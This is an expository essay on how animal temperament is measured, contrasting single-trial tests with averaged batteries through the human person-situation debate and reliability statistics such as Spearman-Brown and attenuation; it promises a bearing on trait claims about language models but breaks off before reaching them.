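# Single tests and aggregated batteries in measuring animal temperament, and what they imply for trait claims about language models

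## What an animal temperament test is and what its score is taken to show

An animal temperament test is a standardized situation in which an observer records what one animal does, to judge how it tends to behave in general. Psychologists and pharmacologists use such tests on laboratory rats and mice, ecologists use them on wild birds and fish, and animal shelters use them to decide which dogs to offer for adoption. Most tests take minutes, and an animal often takes each one only once before the researcher describes it as, for example, "bold", "fearful" or "aggressive". Researchers have begun to describe language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, in similar words. In both cases, the question is how much behaviour one has to see before naming a trait.

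An experimenter moves a rat from its home cage to a walled arena it has never seen. For five minutes the rat keeps close to the wall and hardly enters the middle. The experimenter records a low centre time and calls the rat fearful. The word may be a fair description of those five minutes, but applying it to the rat implies that this rat keeps to the wall more than other rats do, that it would do so again next week, and that it is also timid in situations other than an open arena.

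Kaiser and Müller's *What Is an Animal Personality?* turns these commitments into formal conditions. On their account, an animal has a trait only if it belongs to a population whose members score differently on the behaviours that indicate the trait. Scores on most of those behaviours must also correlate over time, across at least two measurements. The behaviours must correlate with one another, and the animal must show at least two of them in different contexts. Testing thirty rats once each can show that their scores differ, but not that the differences last or carry over to another situation. A single rat tested alone cannot be fearful in this sense, because the trait is defined by comparison with other rats.

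Kaiser and Müller also regard traits as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass, which appears only when something strikes the glass. Experimenters can't observe a disposition directly, so they set up conditions that should bring it out and infer it from how the animal behaves.

### Terms

A temperament trait is a behavioural tendency that lasts over time, shows across situations and differs between individuals. Most writers on animals use "temperament" and "personality" interchangeably, as the review *Temperament in Domestic Cats* notes. Réale, Reader and colleagues (2007), in *Integrating animal temperament within ecology and evolution*, still allow scores to shift with age or conditions, so long as the differences between individuals largely remain. For example, every rat may grow calmer with age while the most timid rat stays the most timid. They sort traits into five categories that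 many ecologists have since adopted: boldness (the response to risk), exploration (the response to novelty), activity, sociability and aggressiveness.

The term is sometimes used more loosely. Réale and colleagues themselves ask for consistency over time "and/or" across situations, so either is enough. In farming research, according to *Consistent Individual Behavioral Variation*, temperament can mean the response to one specific context, as in a cow's "milking temperament". This narrower usage does little harm while the name includes the context, but it becomes a problem when someone drops the context and calls an animal "fearful" because it was "slow to leave the wall of an open field".

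A trial is one exposure of one individual to one test. An occasion is a separate time when someone tests the individual, so two trials on Monday and one on Friday make three trials on two occasions. A single-episode test is an assessment based on one trial or one session. A battery is a set of different tests given to the same individual, in one session or several. The last two terms overlap. If a shelter gives a dog eight different tests in one twenty-minute session, the assessment is both a battery and a single-episode test, and if the dog is having a bad morning, that affects all eight results.

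### The standard tests

The open field is among the oldest temperament tests. The psychologist Calvin Hall introduced it in the early 1930s and counted a rat's droppings as an index of timidity. Walsh and Cummins (1976), in *The Open-Field Test*, describe its essential features as an unfamiliar open space and a surrounding wall that prevents escape. Almost everything else varied between laboratories, including the arena's size, shape, colour and lighting. Walsh and Cummins listed more than 50 measures that experimenters had taken. Today experimenters usually record how far the animal travels and how long it spends in the centre rather than along the walls, over at least five minutes. They either place the animal in the arena (a "forced" open field) or let it choose whether to enter from a refuge (a "free" one).

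The elevated plus-maze is a cross-shaped platform, typically 50 centimetres above the floor. Two of its arms have opaque walls and the other two are open. The experimenter places a rodent at the centre and records how often it enters each kind of arm and how long it stays there. Researchers interpret more time in the closed arms as more anxiety.

The light-dark box has a large, bright compartment and a dark compartment half its size, connected by a small passage. The usual score is the time the animal spends in the dark. Gencturk and Unal (*Rodent tests of depression and anxiety*, 2024) group this test with the plus-maze and the open field because all three set the urge to explore against the urge to avoid bright, exposed places.

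In an emergence test, the experimenter either starts the animal in a shelter and times how long it takes to come out, or startles it in its home cage and times how long it takes to resume what it was doing. That time is the score, and a short time counts as boldness.

A shelter-dog evaluation is a series of short exercises. A staff member may handle the dog, approach it while it eats, and introduce a stranger or another dog. Shelters use the results to identify aggressive dogs and to predict behaviour problems after adoption. ASPCApro's *Shelter C-BARQ Evaluation Research*, a page for shelter professionals, cautions that such an evaluation gives only partial information, from one context in which unfamiliar people handle the dog.

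All of these scores need interpreting. A rat may stay by the wall because it is frightened, because it has little urge to explore, or because it moves little and the experimenter happened to put it down there. Walsh and Cummins point out that a motionless animal may be frozen with fright or asleep. They also list things the rat responds to besides the arena, such as its removal from the home cage, the journey to the test room, and any earlier experience of the test. In most experiments researchers hope the animal will get used to such things and ignore them, but in the open field they are part of the stimulus.

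### Correlation, reliability and validity

Suppose five rats spend 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 seconds in the centre of an open field on Monday and, in the same order, 25, 15, 45, 35 and 55 seconds there on Tuesday. The correlation coefficient, written *r*, measures how closely the two sets of scores are related. It runs from −1 (the higher a rat scored on Monday, the lower it scored on Tuesday, in perfect proportion) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1 (perfect agreement in relative position).

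To calculate *r*, we subtract Monday's average of 30 from each rat's Monday score and Tuesday's average of 35 from its Tuesday score. We then multiply each rat's two differences and add up the products, which gives 800. Dividing this by 1,000, a number that reflects how spread out the scores were on the two days, gives *r* = 0.8. If every rat had spent exactly five seconds longer in the centre on Tuesday, *r* would have been 1, because a shift shared by all the animals does not affect the coefficient.

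Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between individuals rather than error. Error covers anything that changes a rat's score on one day but not on another, such as rough handling, a slammed door or the smell of the previous occupant. If the two trials are equivalent and Monday's errors are unrelated to Tuesday's, the correlation between the two days' scores estimates the reliability of one trial. An *r* of 0.8 then means that about four-fifths of the variation in a single day's scores comes from lasting differences. (The example uses five rats to keep the arithmetic short, but that is far too few for a trustworthy estimate.) Biologists usually call this repeatability and define it as the variance between individuals divided by the total variance.

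Because reliability is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between animals, it depends on how much the animals differ as well as on how consistently each one behaves. If an arena is so alarming that nearly every rat freezes, reliability can be low even though each rat does much the same thing every time. Researchers also use "reliability" to mean agreement between observers. Two people scoring the same video can agree on what a rat did even if the rat behaves quite differently the next day.

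Validity is how far a score reflects the trait it is named after. Carter, Feeney and colleagues (2012), in *Animal personality*, borrow an analogy from psychology in which the researcher is an archer and the trait is the target. Reliability is how tightly the arrows cluster, and validity is how close they land to the centre, so a measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, a laboratory that recorded the length of its rats' tails as "fearfulness" would get almost identical results every day, but those results would not measure fearfulness.

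A test can give consistent scores while measuring the wrong trait. Suppose five rats differ lastingly in how much they move about, but hardly at all in fear. The time each rat spends in the centre of an arena will be consistent from day to day, and an experimenter who takes it as a measure of fear will in fact be measuring activity reliably. Further trials in the same arena would only make that measure of activity more precise.

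Carter and colleagues describe two forms of this confusion over names. The "jingle" fallacy is using one label for two different traits, as when "exploration" means both approaching a strange object voluntarily and moving around an arena the animal cannot leave. The "jangle" fallacy is using two labels for the same trait.

### Three questions about one score

People who call a temperament test "validated" often fail to distinguish three questions: whether the animal would behave the same way tomorrow, whether it would behave the same way in a different test, and whether its score predicts behaviour that matters outside the test. A yes to one of these does not establish a yes to the others.

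A single trial may catch a passing state rather than a stable trait. Gencturk and Unal report this criticism of the plus-maze and similar tests, which are said to measure how anxious the animal is at the moment rather than how anxious it is in general. Repeating the test checks whether the behavior is stable over time. Kaiser and Müller treat a repeat within a few days as a check on whether there is a trait at all, and a repeat after months or years as a way to study how the trait develops.

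Only a second, different test can show whether the behaviour carries over. If fear keeps the rat at the wall, the same rat should also be slow to leave a shelter. When two tests of a supposed trait correlate, psychologists call this convergent validity. According to Carter and colleagues, tests may fail to correlate because the animals' behaviour is specific to the situation or because the tests measure different traits. Two tests alone are not enough to tell which. Similar tests may also correlate because of a feature they share rather than the trait they are meant to measure. Réale and colleagues give the example of several tests that all take place in an unfamiliar tank, where a fish that is uneasy in strange tanks will look timid every time. The plus-maze and the light-dark box may correlate for the same kind of reason, since both offer a rodent a dark, enclosed place to hide.

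Which behaviour matters depends on who is using the test. An ecologist may want to know whether bold birds die younger, a drug developer whether a compound that changes the score will calm patients, and a shelter whether a particular dog will bite someone in its new home. The shelter needs an answer about one individual, which is harder to get than a relationship across a group. The National Canine Research Council, summarizing a 2019 paper by Patronek, Bradley and Arps, calls the group relationship "predictive validity" and the accuracy for individuals "predictive ability".

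A test score can correlate with biting across a group of dogs even when most of the dogs that fail would never bite. In an invented example, 10 of 100 shelter dogs would bite after adoption. An evaluation fails 8 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 that would never bite. Failing and biting correlate at about 0.4, which many psychologists would consider respectable, yet 18 of the 26 dogs that failed would never bite. A shelter may never discover this, because it may not place the dogs that fail. *Behavioral evaluation and demographic information in the assessment of aggressiveness* (Horowitz and Bollen, 2008) analysed evaluations of 2,017 shelter dogs but could not follow up the predictions for that reason.

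Any of these answers can differ from the others. A dog that growls at strangers in its kennel every day of the week shows behavior that is stable from day to day, but it may be calm in a living room. Another dog's reaction to a hand near its food bowl may be unrelated to how it treats strangers and still predict quite well that it will guard its food at home. The shelter has then learned something useful about one habit without having found a broad trait.

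### Why one trial became usual

Researchers rely on single tests largely for practical reasons. Walsh and Cummins attribute the popularity of the open-field test to its simple apparatus and to how quickly and easily experimenters can measure clearly defined behaviours in it. Many experimenters gave each animal only one trial, which Walsh and Cummins considered of doubtful value. Field biologists also have trouble catching the same animal again, and *A physiological profile approach to animal temperament* cites limited time, resources and feasibility as reasons animal studies do not always use several tests, the way psychologists do.

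One trial also seemed sufficient because many of these tests were originally used to compare groups. A pharmacologist who gives a drug to one group of rats and a placebo to another compares their average scores. Accidents that distort one rat's score tend to cancel out over a group, so a trial that is too noisy to characterize any single rat can still detect the effect of a drug. Researchers who wanted to characterize individuals then adopted the same five-minute procedure, but one trial per animal doesn't average out the accidents that affect an individual's score.

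A test of the response to novelty works properly only once, because after the first trial the animal is no longer naive. Réale and colleagues suggest that an animal which has been in the open field many times may no longer be exploring, and that its score might then be better read as boldness. Using a new object for each trial helps, but they add that an animal may get used to novelty itself. Repeating the test to get a steadier score therefore risks measuring something else by the end. Using several different tests, each new to the animal, avoids some of this difficulty, but it takes more equipment and time, and the animal still gradually gets used to being tested.

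## How human psychology came to the principle of aggregation

Psychologists argued for almost sixty years over whether people have broad traits such as honesty or sociability. Much of the argument was about whether researchers should judge a person by single acts or by an average of many. Aggregation means averaging or summing scores over occasions, measures, tests or observers. The case for it came from studies of schoolchildren and students, but it applies equally to measuring a rat's behavior during five minutes in an arena.

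### Hartshorne and May's tests of character

Between 1928 and 1930 the American researchers Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May published, with colleagues, the three volumes of *Studies in the Nature of Character*. They had used 33 behavioural tests of honesty, helpfulness and self-control to observe about 11,000 pupils, who did not know what the tests were for. In one type of test, the researchers secretly copied each pupil's answers to a written test, then returned the papers with a key and asked the pupils to mark their own work. A changed answer showed that the pupil had cheated. In *Personality and Social Psychology*, Krahe describes other tests that gave children a chance to steal money at a party, during play or in the classroom.

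If honesty is a trait, a child who cheats more than most on a school test should also steal more than most at a party. Hartshorne and May found little sign of this, with correlations between different measures of deceit from about zero to .31. They concluded that children have no general disposition to be honest or dishonest, and that whether a child deceives depends mainly on the situation.

The five tests of altruism also correlated only weakly with one another. In one test, each child received a pencil case and could give some of its contents to children who had none. The correlation between any two tests averaged about .20, so one test accounted for only about 4 per cent (.20 squared) of the variation in another. But when the researchers combined the five tests into a battery, the total score correlated at .61 with the child's reputation for altruism among teachers and classmates.

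Fifty years later, J. Philippe Rushton, Charles Brainerd and Michael Pressley emphasised this contrast in *Behavioral Development and Construct Validity* (1983), their defence of aggregation. They took the .61 as evidence that children differ consistently in altruism, and argued that readers who looked only at the .20 had mistaken the weakness of single tests for the absence of a trait.

The first figure correlates one test with another and the second correlates a battery with a reputation, so the two are not quite comparable. If the five tests were interchangeable, each would have correlated with reputation at about .37. So combining the tests accounts for the rise from .37 to .61. The rest of the gap arises because reputation is a better measure than a second short test, since teachers and classmates have watched the child for months and their opinion is already a rough average of many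 acts.

Hartshorne and May knew that one test was too few. They compared a single test of deception to a single test of intelligence, and wrote that with ten tests of classroom deception they could safely predict a pupil's average conduct in ten similar situations. They could still deny that honesty is a general trait, because their data allowed a fair prediction of a child's average over many occasions but a very poor one of what the child would do next.

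The psychologist Gordon Allport raised a different objection in 1937. Hartshorne and May had assumed that lying and stealing express the same trait in every child. As Krahe explains, a child might lie to escape punishment but have no reason to steal because they have ample pocket money. This behaviour makes sense and may recur reliably, but it lowers the correlation between lying and stealing. A correlation across a whole sample is also weak evidence about any one member. If two people out of four change greatly between situations while the other two hardly change, the ranking of all four will shift, and the correlation will be low even though half the group behaved consistently.

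### Mischel's case against broad traits

Walter Mischel, an American psychologist, turned these scattered doubts into a general attack in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). He reviewed studies that had measured the same people's behaviour in different situations, including Hartshorne and May's. Fleeson (2004) reports in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* that the correlations Mischel found were no higher than about .3 to .4. At .3, behaviour in one situation accounts for 9 per cent of the variation in behaviour in another. Fleeson gives the example that the most talkative people at a party are not likely to be the most talkative in a seminar.

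Mischel also argued that circumstances readily alter behaviour, including behaviour in psychological tests. He preferred to measure what people do in specific situations without treating it as a sign of something underlying. Donald Peterson reached a similar view in a book on clinical assessment the same year. *Consistency Within and Across Situations*, a chapter on psychological measurement, reports one finding Peterson reviewed, that the number and kind of answers people gave to inkblots depended on whether the examiner was friendly or distant. The same doubt applies to a rat's open-field score, because handling can affect it.

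Trait psychologists held that people keep their rank order from one situation to another, which Krahe calls relative consistency. Everyone may talk less in a seminar than at a party, so long as the most talkative person at one is still the most talkative at the other. Low correlations count against this claim. Critics sometimes took Mischel to be refuting a stronger claim that hardly anyone held, that an honest person is equally honest everywhere. Krahe calls this absolute consistency.

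Mischel doubted that a person's behaviour carries over from one kind of situation to another, not that people stay the same over the years. Krahe cites studies in which personality ratings correlated at .70 or above over intervals of up to thirty years, and notes that neither side seriously disputed such results.

### Epstein's reply

Seymour Epstein, a psychologist at the University of Massachusetts, thought that Mischel had drawn a conclusion about people from a weakness in the measurements. A single act is a poor measure of anything about a person, because so much else affects it. In *The Stability of Behavior* (1979), he tested this by having students record their emotions and behaviour every day for several weeks, including countable acts such as telephone calls made and letters written. He also collected ratings by observers, to check that the results did not depend on the students'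 self-reports.

Epstein correlated the students' scores on one day with their scores on another, then did the same with averages over more and more days, typically comparing odd-numbered days with even-numbered ones. Single days generally correlated at less than .30, about where Mischel had put the limit. Averages over about two weeks, from the same students answering the same questions, often correlated at more than .80.

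Suppose a sociable student spends Tuesday in bed with a cold and makes no phone calls. That day the student looks like a recluse, while a shy classmate who is organizing a party looks outgoing. Over fourteen days, such accidents raise and lower each student's score and largely cancel out. The difference in sociability affects the scores in the same direction every day, so it remains in the average.

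In a second paper, in 1980, Epstein applied the argument to laboratory research. Many experiments rest on one session, and he argued that their results depend so heavily on incidental conditions that other researchers often fail to replicate them. He described averaging over individuals, over situations or stimuli, over occasions, and over methods of measurement. Laboratory researchers already averaged over individuals, as in the drug trials described earlier.

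Averaging a student's telephone calls over two weeks, as Epstein did, shows that the student consistently makes many calls or few, but it leaves open whether people who make many calls also talk more in seminars. The days in his records included varied situations, but these came from each student's own life, and many recurred from one week to the next.

### The principle as Rushton, Brainerd and Pressley put it

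Rushton and his co-authors stated the argument in general form in 1983. They described the principle of aggregation as the idea that the sum of a set of measurements is a more stable and representative estimate than any single measurement in the set. Every measurement contains some error, and these errors tend to average out when researchers combine many measurements, which makes it easier to see what the measurements have in common.

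They applied the principle to a dozen areas of developmental psychology in which researchers had reported disappointingly small correlations, and argued that the researchers in each area had taken too few measurements. Their examples included laboratory rats as well as people. Psychologists already followed the principle in intelligence testing, where nobody would judge a child by one question. *Consistency Within and Across Situations* gives the example of a thirty-item test, whose total score is likely to predict an outcome better than any single item. In studies of character and temperament, however, researchers had often treated one act as if it were the whole test.

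Aggregation reduces error only if the errors differ from one measurement to the next. If a teacher dislikes a particular boy and rates him as aggressive every week for fifteen weeks, the same dislike will affect every rating, and the average will be very steady but still unfair to him.

Aggregation also changes what a trait claim predicts. According to *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter, someone who calls a person friendly is usually describing how that person will act over the long run rather than predicting one act at one moment. That is reasonable when choosing a roommate, but an average is less useful to a shelter that wants to know whether a dog will ever bite a child.

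### Averages of daily behaviour

Later researchers used alarms and pocket computers to collect far more observations of each person. In *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, Diener and Larsen (1984) gave 42 students watches that went off at two random times a day for six weeks. At each alarm the students rated how they felt and noted what they were doing, which produced 3,512 reports. Single responses were rarely very consistent, but average levels tended to be stable over time and consistent between situations as different as work and recreation, or company and solitude. Averages three weeks apart correlated at .79 for pleasant feelings and .81 for unpleasant ones.

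These figures might simply reflect students' habits in using the rating scale, with one person marking "4" where another would mark "2". Diener and Larsen measured these habits, along with the wish to make a good impression, and statistically controlled for both. The two correlations fell only to .76 and .77. But most of the ratings concerned feelings, and mood may carry over between situations more easily than conduct.

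Fleeson asked people to rate their behaviour on five broad traits, from 1 to 7, several times a day for a few weeks. Each person's behaviour varied about as much as their emotions did, and more than the averages differed between people, so a single moment was a poor guide to how someone usually acted. Yet each person's average was almost the same from one week to another, with correlations typically around .9. Fleeson concluded that the situationists had been right about single moments and the trait psychologists about averages.

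More recent figures suggest that a single moment may be somewhat more informative than that. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, which also used repeated ratings in daily life, found that differences between people accounted for 48 per cent of the variation in momentary extraversion and 58 per cent in momentary agreeableness. These shares are well above what Mischel's ceiling would suggest, though when people rate themselves, part of the share may reflect lasting habits of self-description.

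A more serious difficulty with averages from daily life is that they may reflect people's routines. A student who attends the same lectures and eats with the same friends every week will behave similarly every week, possibly because of the timetable. Fleeson and Law (2015), in *Trait enactments as density distributions*, therefore brought 97 people into the laboratory for twenty one-hour sessions each. The researchers controlled the situations, and 183 observers rated the participants' behaviour. Individual differences in average behaviour were still consistent, with correlations of about .80, which Fleeson and Law took to mean that the people, and not their routines, produced the consistency. The observers' ratings also confirmed that most of the variation lay within each person, so participants in the earlier studies had not merely imagined how much they changed.

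This is the closest human parallel to testing an animal in a standard arena. Observers at one of those sessions would have had a standardized test and an hour of a person's behaviour to rate. That is far more than researchers get from most rats, but much of what the observers saw would still have been specific to that hour.

### One assessment of a child or many

Researchers who study child development often assess children once and then measure the outcome years later. If the first score is unreliable, its correlation with the outcome will be too low, and the researchers may conclude that early temperament hardly matters.

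Zentner, Smolkina and Venables (2014), in *Effects of measurement aggregation on predicting externalizing problems from preschool behaviour*, measured how much difference aggregation makes, using records from a long-running project in Mauritius. Two nursery teachers had rated the aggressive behaviour of 99 four-year-olds every week for fifteen weeks. Researchers assessed the same children again at eight and ten for "externalizing" problems (outwardly directed ones such as aggression). Averaging several weekly ratings substantially raised both the reliability of the preschool scores and their correlation with the later problems. Combining the assessments at eight and ten into one outcome score raised the correlation further.

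The second gain comes from measuring the outcome more reliably. Any measure of a child's behaviour at eight also contains error, so a good predictor will look bad if researchers check it against a poor record of the outcome. The same problem arises when researchers validate a dog test against a single report from the new owner.

The prediction over four to six years also helps address the concern that a teacher was unfair. A teacher's settled opinion of a child could make fifteen weekly ratings agree whether or not it was accurate. It is harder to see how a groundless opinion could predict which children would have problems at age ten.

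Parade, Dickstein and colleagues (2015), in *Stability of child behavioral style in the first 30 months of life*, found the same pattern in younger children. Observers and mothers rated children's behaviour eight times in each of three periods, when the children were about 8, 15 and 30 months old. Ratings from single occasions showed low to moderate stability from one period to the next, while averages of the eight observations were more stable. The researchers concluded that judging whether temperament has changed between periods requires several observations within each period, because otherwise unreliable measurement can be mistaken for change in the child.

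Mothers' ratings were generally more stable than observers'. Like the teachers and classmates in Hartshorne and May's study, a mother draws on far more than the current occasion, which could explain the stability. But she may also have formed a view of her child that she no longer revises, and greater stability alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

### Stability without consistency across situations

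Mischel did not accept that Epstein had answered him. In a study published in 1982, he and Philip Peake recorded 19 kinds of conscientious behaviour among students at Carleton College in Minnesota, such as attending lectures, keeping appointments on time and handing in neat work. They observed most kinds repeatedly. When they averaged over occasions, the same kind of behaviour was quite stable over time, with a mean correlation of about .65. Different kinds still correlated with one another at only about .13, so a student who was reliably punctual for lectures could also be reliably untidy.

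Averaging over occasions had therefore done what Epstein promised, but it had not produced the broad trait. Krahe reports that Mischel and Peake then proposed that psychologists treat consistency only as stability over time and stop looking for it across situations.

Rushton and his colleagues agreed with part of this. They pointed out that repeating one item many times measures that item precisely but does not establish a trait. If a student arrives late for the same nine o'clock lecture every week of the term, an observer learns something dependable about the student and that lecture, but the cause may be carelessness or a late bus. To tell which, the observer has to check whether the student is careless about other things. Similarly, testing a rat in the open field twenty times gives a precise measure of its behavior there, but does not establish that the behavior reflects a trait.

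In reply to the rest of the objection, they argued that Mischel and Peake should also have averaged over the different kinds of behaviour. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliable an average will be from the reliability of one measurement. By this formula, an average of 19 behaviours that correlate with each other at only .13 would correlate at about .74 with an average of 19 more like them. By this calculation, the Carleton students did differ in general conscientiousness, though each single behaviour was a very weak sign of it.

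The same arithmetic shows that Mischel and Peake were partly right. The average of the 19 behaviours has an expected correlation of only about .31 with a single new one. Aggregation improves the score, but chance events still affect the single act being predicted. Predictions of whether a particular student will keep a particular appointment therefore stay close to Mischel's ceiling, however many observations go into the score.

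The evidence on consistency across situations is still mixed. Diener and Larsen found that averages agreed well between work and recreation, but mainly for feelings. *Consistency Within and Across Situations* cites a study of 140 undergraduates by David Funder and Randall Colvin (1991), who found that behaviour was consistent between laboratory and everyday settings, though some kinds of behaviour were more consistent than others.

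One may also doubt whether lecture attendance and tidiness belong together. Allport had raised this objection earlier, and the psychologist Daryl Bem revived it in 1983, arguing that low correlations reveal a disagreement between the investigator and the people studied about which behaviours count as the same sort of thing. Bem may be right, but this defence is dangerous because an investigator who drops every behaviour that fails to correlate with the others will always end up with a consistent set, without having shown anything about whether the original trait exists. The investigator has to choose the behaviours before seeing the results, or confirm the choice with a fresh sample.

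Others had doubts about what a high correlation between averages means, including Day, Marshall and colleagues in *Some cautionary notes regarding the use of aggregated scores* (1983). With enough days in each average, even a faint difference between people will produce a correlation near .9, and a reader may take this to mean that people behave much the same every day. Epstein's students and Fleeson's participants did not. Researchers can address this problem by reporting the correlation for single occasions next to the one for averages, as Epstein did, and stating how many occasions each average contains.

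### Patterns that an average conceals

A deeper objection is that the variation between situations may be part of the trait. Four decades after his book, Mischel wrote that researchers had been looking for personality in the wrong places, because they assumed it must appear as a stable ranking of people on each kind of behaviour. He and Yuichi Shoda proposed that it appears instead in stable patterns of the form "if this situation, then that behaviour".

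In a study published in 1994, they and Jack Wright looked for such patterns among children at a summer camp. Observers recorded how each child reacted in five situations: when another child teased or provoked them, when another child approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. Some children were more aggressive than their peers when teased, and others when an adult warned them. These individual patterns tended to recur over the summer, especially for verbal aggression.

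Averaging would hide the difference between such children. In an invented example, observers see Anna and Ben each teased six times and warned by an adult six times. Anna lashes out five times when teased and once when warned. Ben lashes out once when teased and five times when warned. Both are aggressive on 6 of 12 occasions, so an average over all 12 makes them look identical. A counsellor who wants to prevent trouble needs to keep Anna from being teased and to speak quietly to Ben instead of warning him, but could not learn this from the average.

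A single underlying cause can even make a person behave in opposite ways in different situations. *Consistency Within and Across Situations* gives an example from David Magnusson and Norman Endler, in which anxiety makes someone talk too much in one situation and withdraw in another. Averaging how much the person talks would give an unremarkable score and hide the anxiety. Krahe calls this kind of orderly change coherence and regards it as the most promising meaning of consistency, though she notes that large-scale research on it had not yet begun when she wrote.

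Defenders of averaging can answer that Anna's overall score is still informative because it separates her from a child who is aggressive on one occasion in 12, which is enough for some purposes. People who believe in patterns also still need to aggregate. If observers had seen Anna teased once and warned once, they could not have known whether her outburst was part of a pattern or just the result of a bad afternoon. They had to average over several teasings and, separately, over several warnings.

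Measuring a pattern therefore takes many observations. Twelve observations of Anna can give one average of 12 or two averages of six, and the difference between the two averages contains the errors of both. With five kinds of situation and six observations of each, the observers would need to see every child 30 times. An experimenter who gives an animal five different tests once each cannot yet tell whether the differences among its scores reflect a lasting pattern or chance.

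## How averaging raises reliability, and why repeating one test is not enough

Epstein's students became far more predictable once he averaged their data across days. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the size of such a gain. It works well for chance influences that differ from one trial to the next, but it doesn't account for influences that stay the same, and many do when an experimenter repeats one test ten times.

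### The Spearman–Brown formula

*How many days are needed?*, a study of how long people must wear an activity tracker, sets out the usual model of a measurement:

X = T + e

Here X is the score on one trial and T is the individual's true level, such as the average time a rat would spend in the centre of the arena over endless trials. The error, e, is the amount by which this trial's score differs from that level. The model assumes that errors average zero, have the same variance for every individual, and are unrelated to T and to one another.

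Because T and e are unrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the scores. (The variance of a set of numbers is the average squared distance from their mean.) The reliability of one trial is therefore

r = var(T) / [var(T) + var(e)]

When the experimenter averages *k* trials, T is unchanged because it is the same in every trial, but the errors partly cancel. The variance of a sum of unrelated errors is the sum of their variances, *k* × var(e). Dividing the summed errors by *k* to get their average divides the variance by *k*², which leaves var(e)/*k*. The average of seven trials has one-seventh of the error variance of a single trial.

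If we set the total variance of one trial at 1, then var(T) is r and var(e) is 1 − r. The reliability of the average is r / [r + (1 − r)/k], and multiplying top and bottom by *k* gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability of the average = k·r / [1 + (k − 1)·r]

If a single trial has a reliability of .37, about the average repeatability biologists have found for animal behaviour, averaging two trials raises the reliability to 0.74/1.37, or .54. Averaging five trials raises it to .75, and averaging seven raises it to .80.

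Early trials raise reliability more than later ones. *Generalized reliability based on distances* explains this using the ratio of true variance to error variance, r/(1 − r), which grows in direct proportion to the number of trials. If one trial has a reliability of .37, its ratio is about 0.59. A reliability of .80 requires a ratio of 4, which takes seven trials, but .90 requires a ratio of 9, which takes sixteen.

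The formula also applies to a battery of different tests, with the average correlation between tests in place of r. Hartshorne and May's five altruism tests correlated at about .20, so their total should have a reliability of 1.00/1.80, or .56. This means that slightly more than half of the variation in the children's totals came from what the five tests had in common.

Researchers often run the calculation backwards to find how many trials they need for a chosen reliability. This is risky when r is small. Reaching .80 takes 36 trials if r is .10, 76 if it is .05 and 196 if it is .02, and researchers can't distinguish these values with a small study. *Temporal Consistency and Averaging Sensitivity of Released Smart-Insole Gait Summaries*, an analysis of walking data from sensors in shoes, gives no required number for measures with reliabilities near zero.

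### Estimating one animal's true level

Reliability describes a group of animals, but it also affects what an experimenter should conclude about one of them. An extreme score is usually extreme partly by chance, so the best estimate of the animal's true level is closer to the group average. According to *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability*, a textbook chapter, we get this estimate by multiplying the score's distance from the average by the reliability, then adding the result to the average.

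Suppose rats in a colony spend 60 seconds in the centre on average, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 20 seconds, and one rat spends 40. If the test's reliability is .37, our best estimate of that rat's true level is 60 − (.37 × 20), or about 53 seconds. If true levels and errors follow bell curves, the rat's true level has about a two-in-three chance of lying between 43 and 62 seconds. That range includes the colony average, so the experimenter has only weak grounds for calling the rat timid.

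If the same rat averages 40 seconds over seven trials, the estimate falls to about 44 seconds and the two-in-three range narrows to 39 to 49. The rat is very probably below average, at least in this arena.

### Why noisy scores hide real correlations

Errors also weaken the correlation between two traits, an effect known as attenuation. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, an old textbook, derives it in a few lines. If the errors in the two scores are unrelated to each other and to the traits, they add nothing to the tendency of the scores to rise and fall together. They do spread the scores out more widely, and the correlation coefficient divides by that spread. The result is

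observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

Suppose that boldness and aggressiveness truly correlate at .60 in a fish population, and that a researcher measures each with one trial of reliability .37. The expected correlation is .60 × .37, or about .22. If the researcher averages seven trials of each, the expected correlation rises to about .48.

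Testing a thousand fish once each would give a very precise estimate of .22, but the estimate would still be biased. To reduce the bias, the researcher has to take more measurements of each fish. Adolph and Hardin (2007) make this point about studies of animal traits generally in *Estimating Phenotypic Correlations*.

Both scores matter. If the researcher averages seven trials of boldness but measures aggressiveness only once, the expected correlation is .33.

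Spearman showed in 1904 how to correct for the attenuation, as Traub recounts in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*. The researcher divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, so .22 becomes about .60 again. This correction requires accurate estimates of reliability. If the researcher in our example had mistakenly put both reliabilities at .20, the corrected correlation would be 1.11, which is impossible. Adolph and Hardin recommend using the uncorrected correlation to test whether a correlation exists. They also warn against correcting correlations between extreme values, such as an animal's fastest sprint. The same warning would apply to a researcher who times a fish's emergence from shelter on five trials and keeps only the shortest time.

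Spearman's correction can be applied to the dispute between Epstein and Mischel by dividing the correlation between different kinds of conscientious behaviour at Carleton College (.13) by the stability of each kind (.65), which gives .20. So even if each behaviour had been measured perfectly, a student's punctuality would have been only weakly related to the neatness of their work. The students had lasting habits, but most of what lasted in each was specific to that habit. The model X = T + e has no separate term for this specific part, which counts as part of T when the researcher repeats the same test and as part of e when the researcher switches to another.

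### Separating the sources of variation

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and early 1970s, splits the single error term into parts with different causes. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, a short teaching text, calls their 1972 book the definitive treatment but too difficult for most beginners. Three variance components are enough for a simple temperament study:

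- The individual component is how much animals differ in their average behaviour over all the tests of interest. A broad trait would show up here.
- The individual-by-test component is how much the animals' ranking changes, in a lasting way, from one test to another. One rat may always be timid in open spaces and relaxed with unfamiliar rats, while another is the reverse.
- The residual is everything that changes from trial to trial, such as a slammed door or a bad night.

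Averaging shrinks each source of error only in proportion to how many different examples of it the experimenter has included. With *t* different tests, each given *n* times, the experimenter divides the individual-by-test component by *t* and the residual by the total number of trials, *t* × *n*. The reliability of the average as a measure of the broad trait is then

individual / [individual + (individual-by-test)/t + residual/(t × n)]

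Suppose the three components are .25, .25 and .50. They add up to 1, so one trial has a reliability of .25. The table compares different ways an experimenter with time for ten trials per animal could arrange them.

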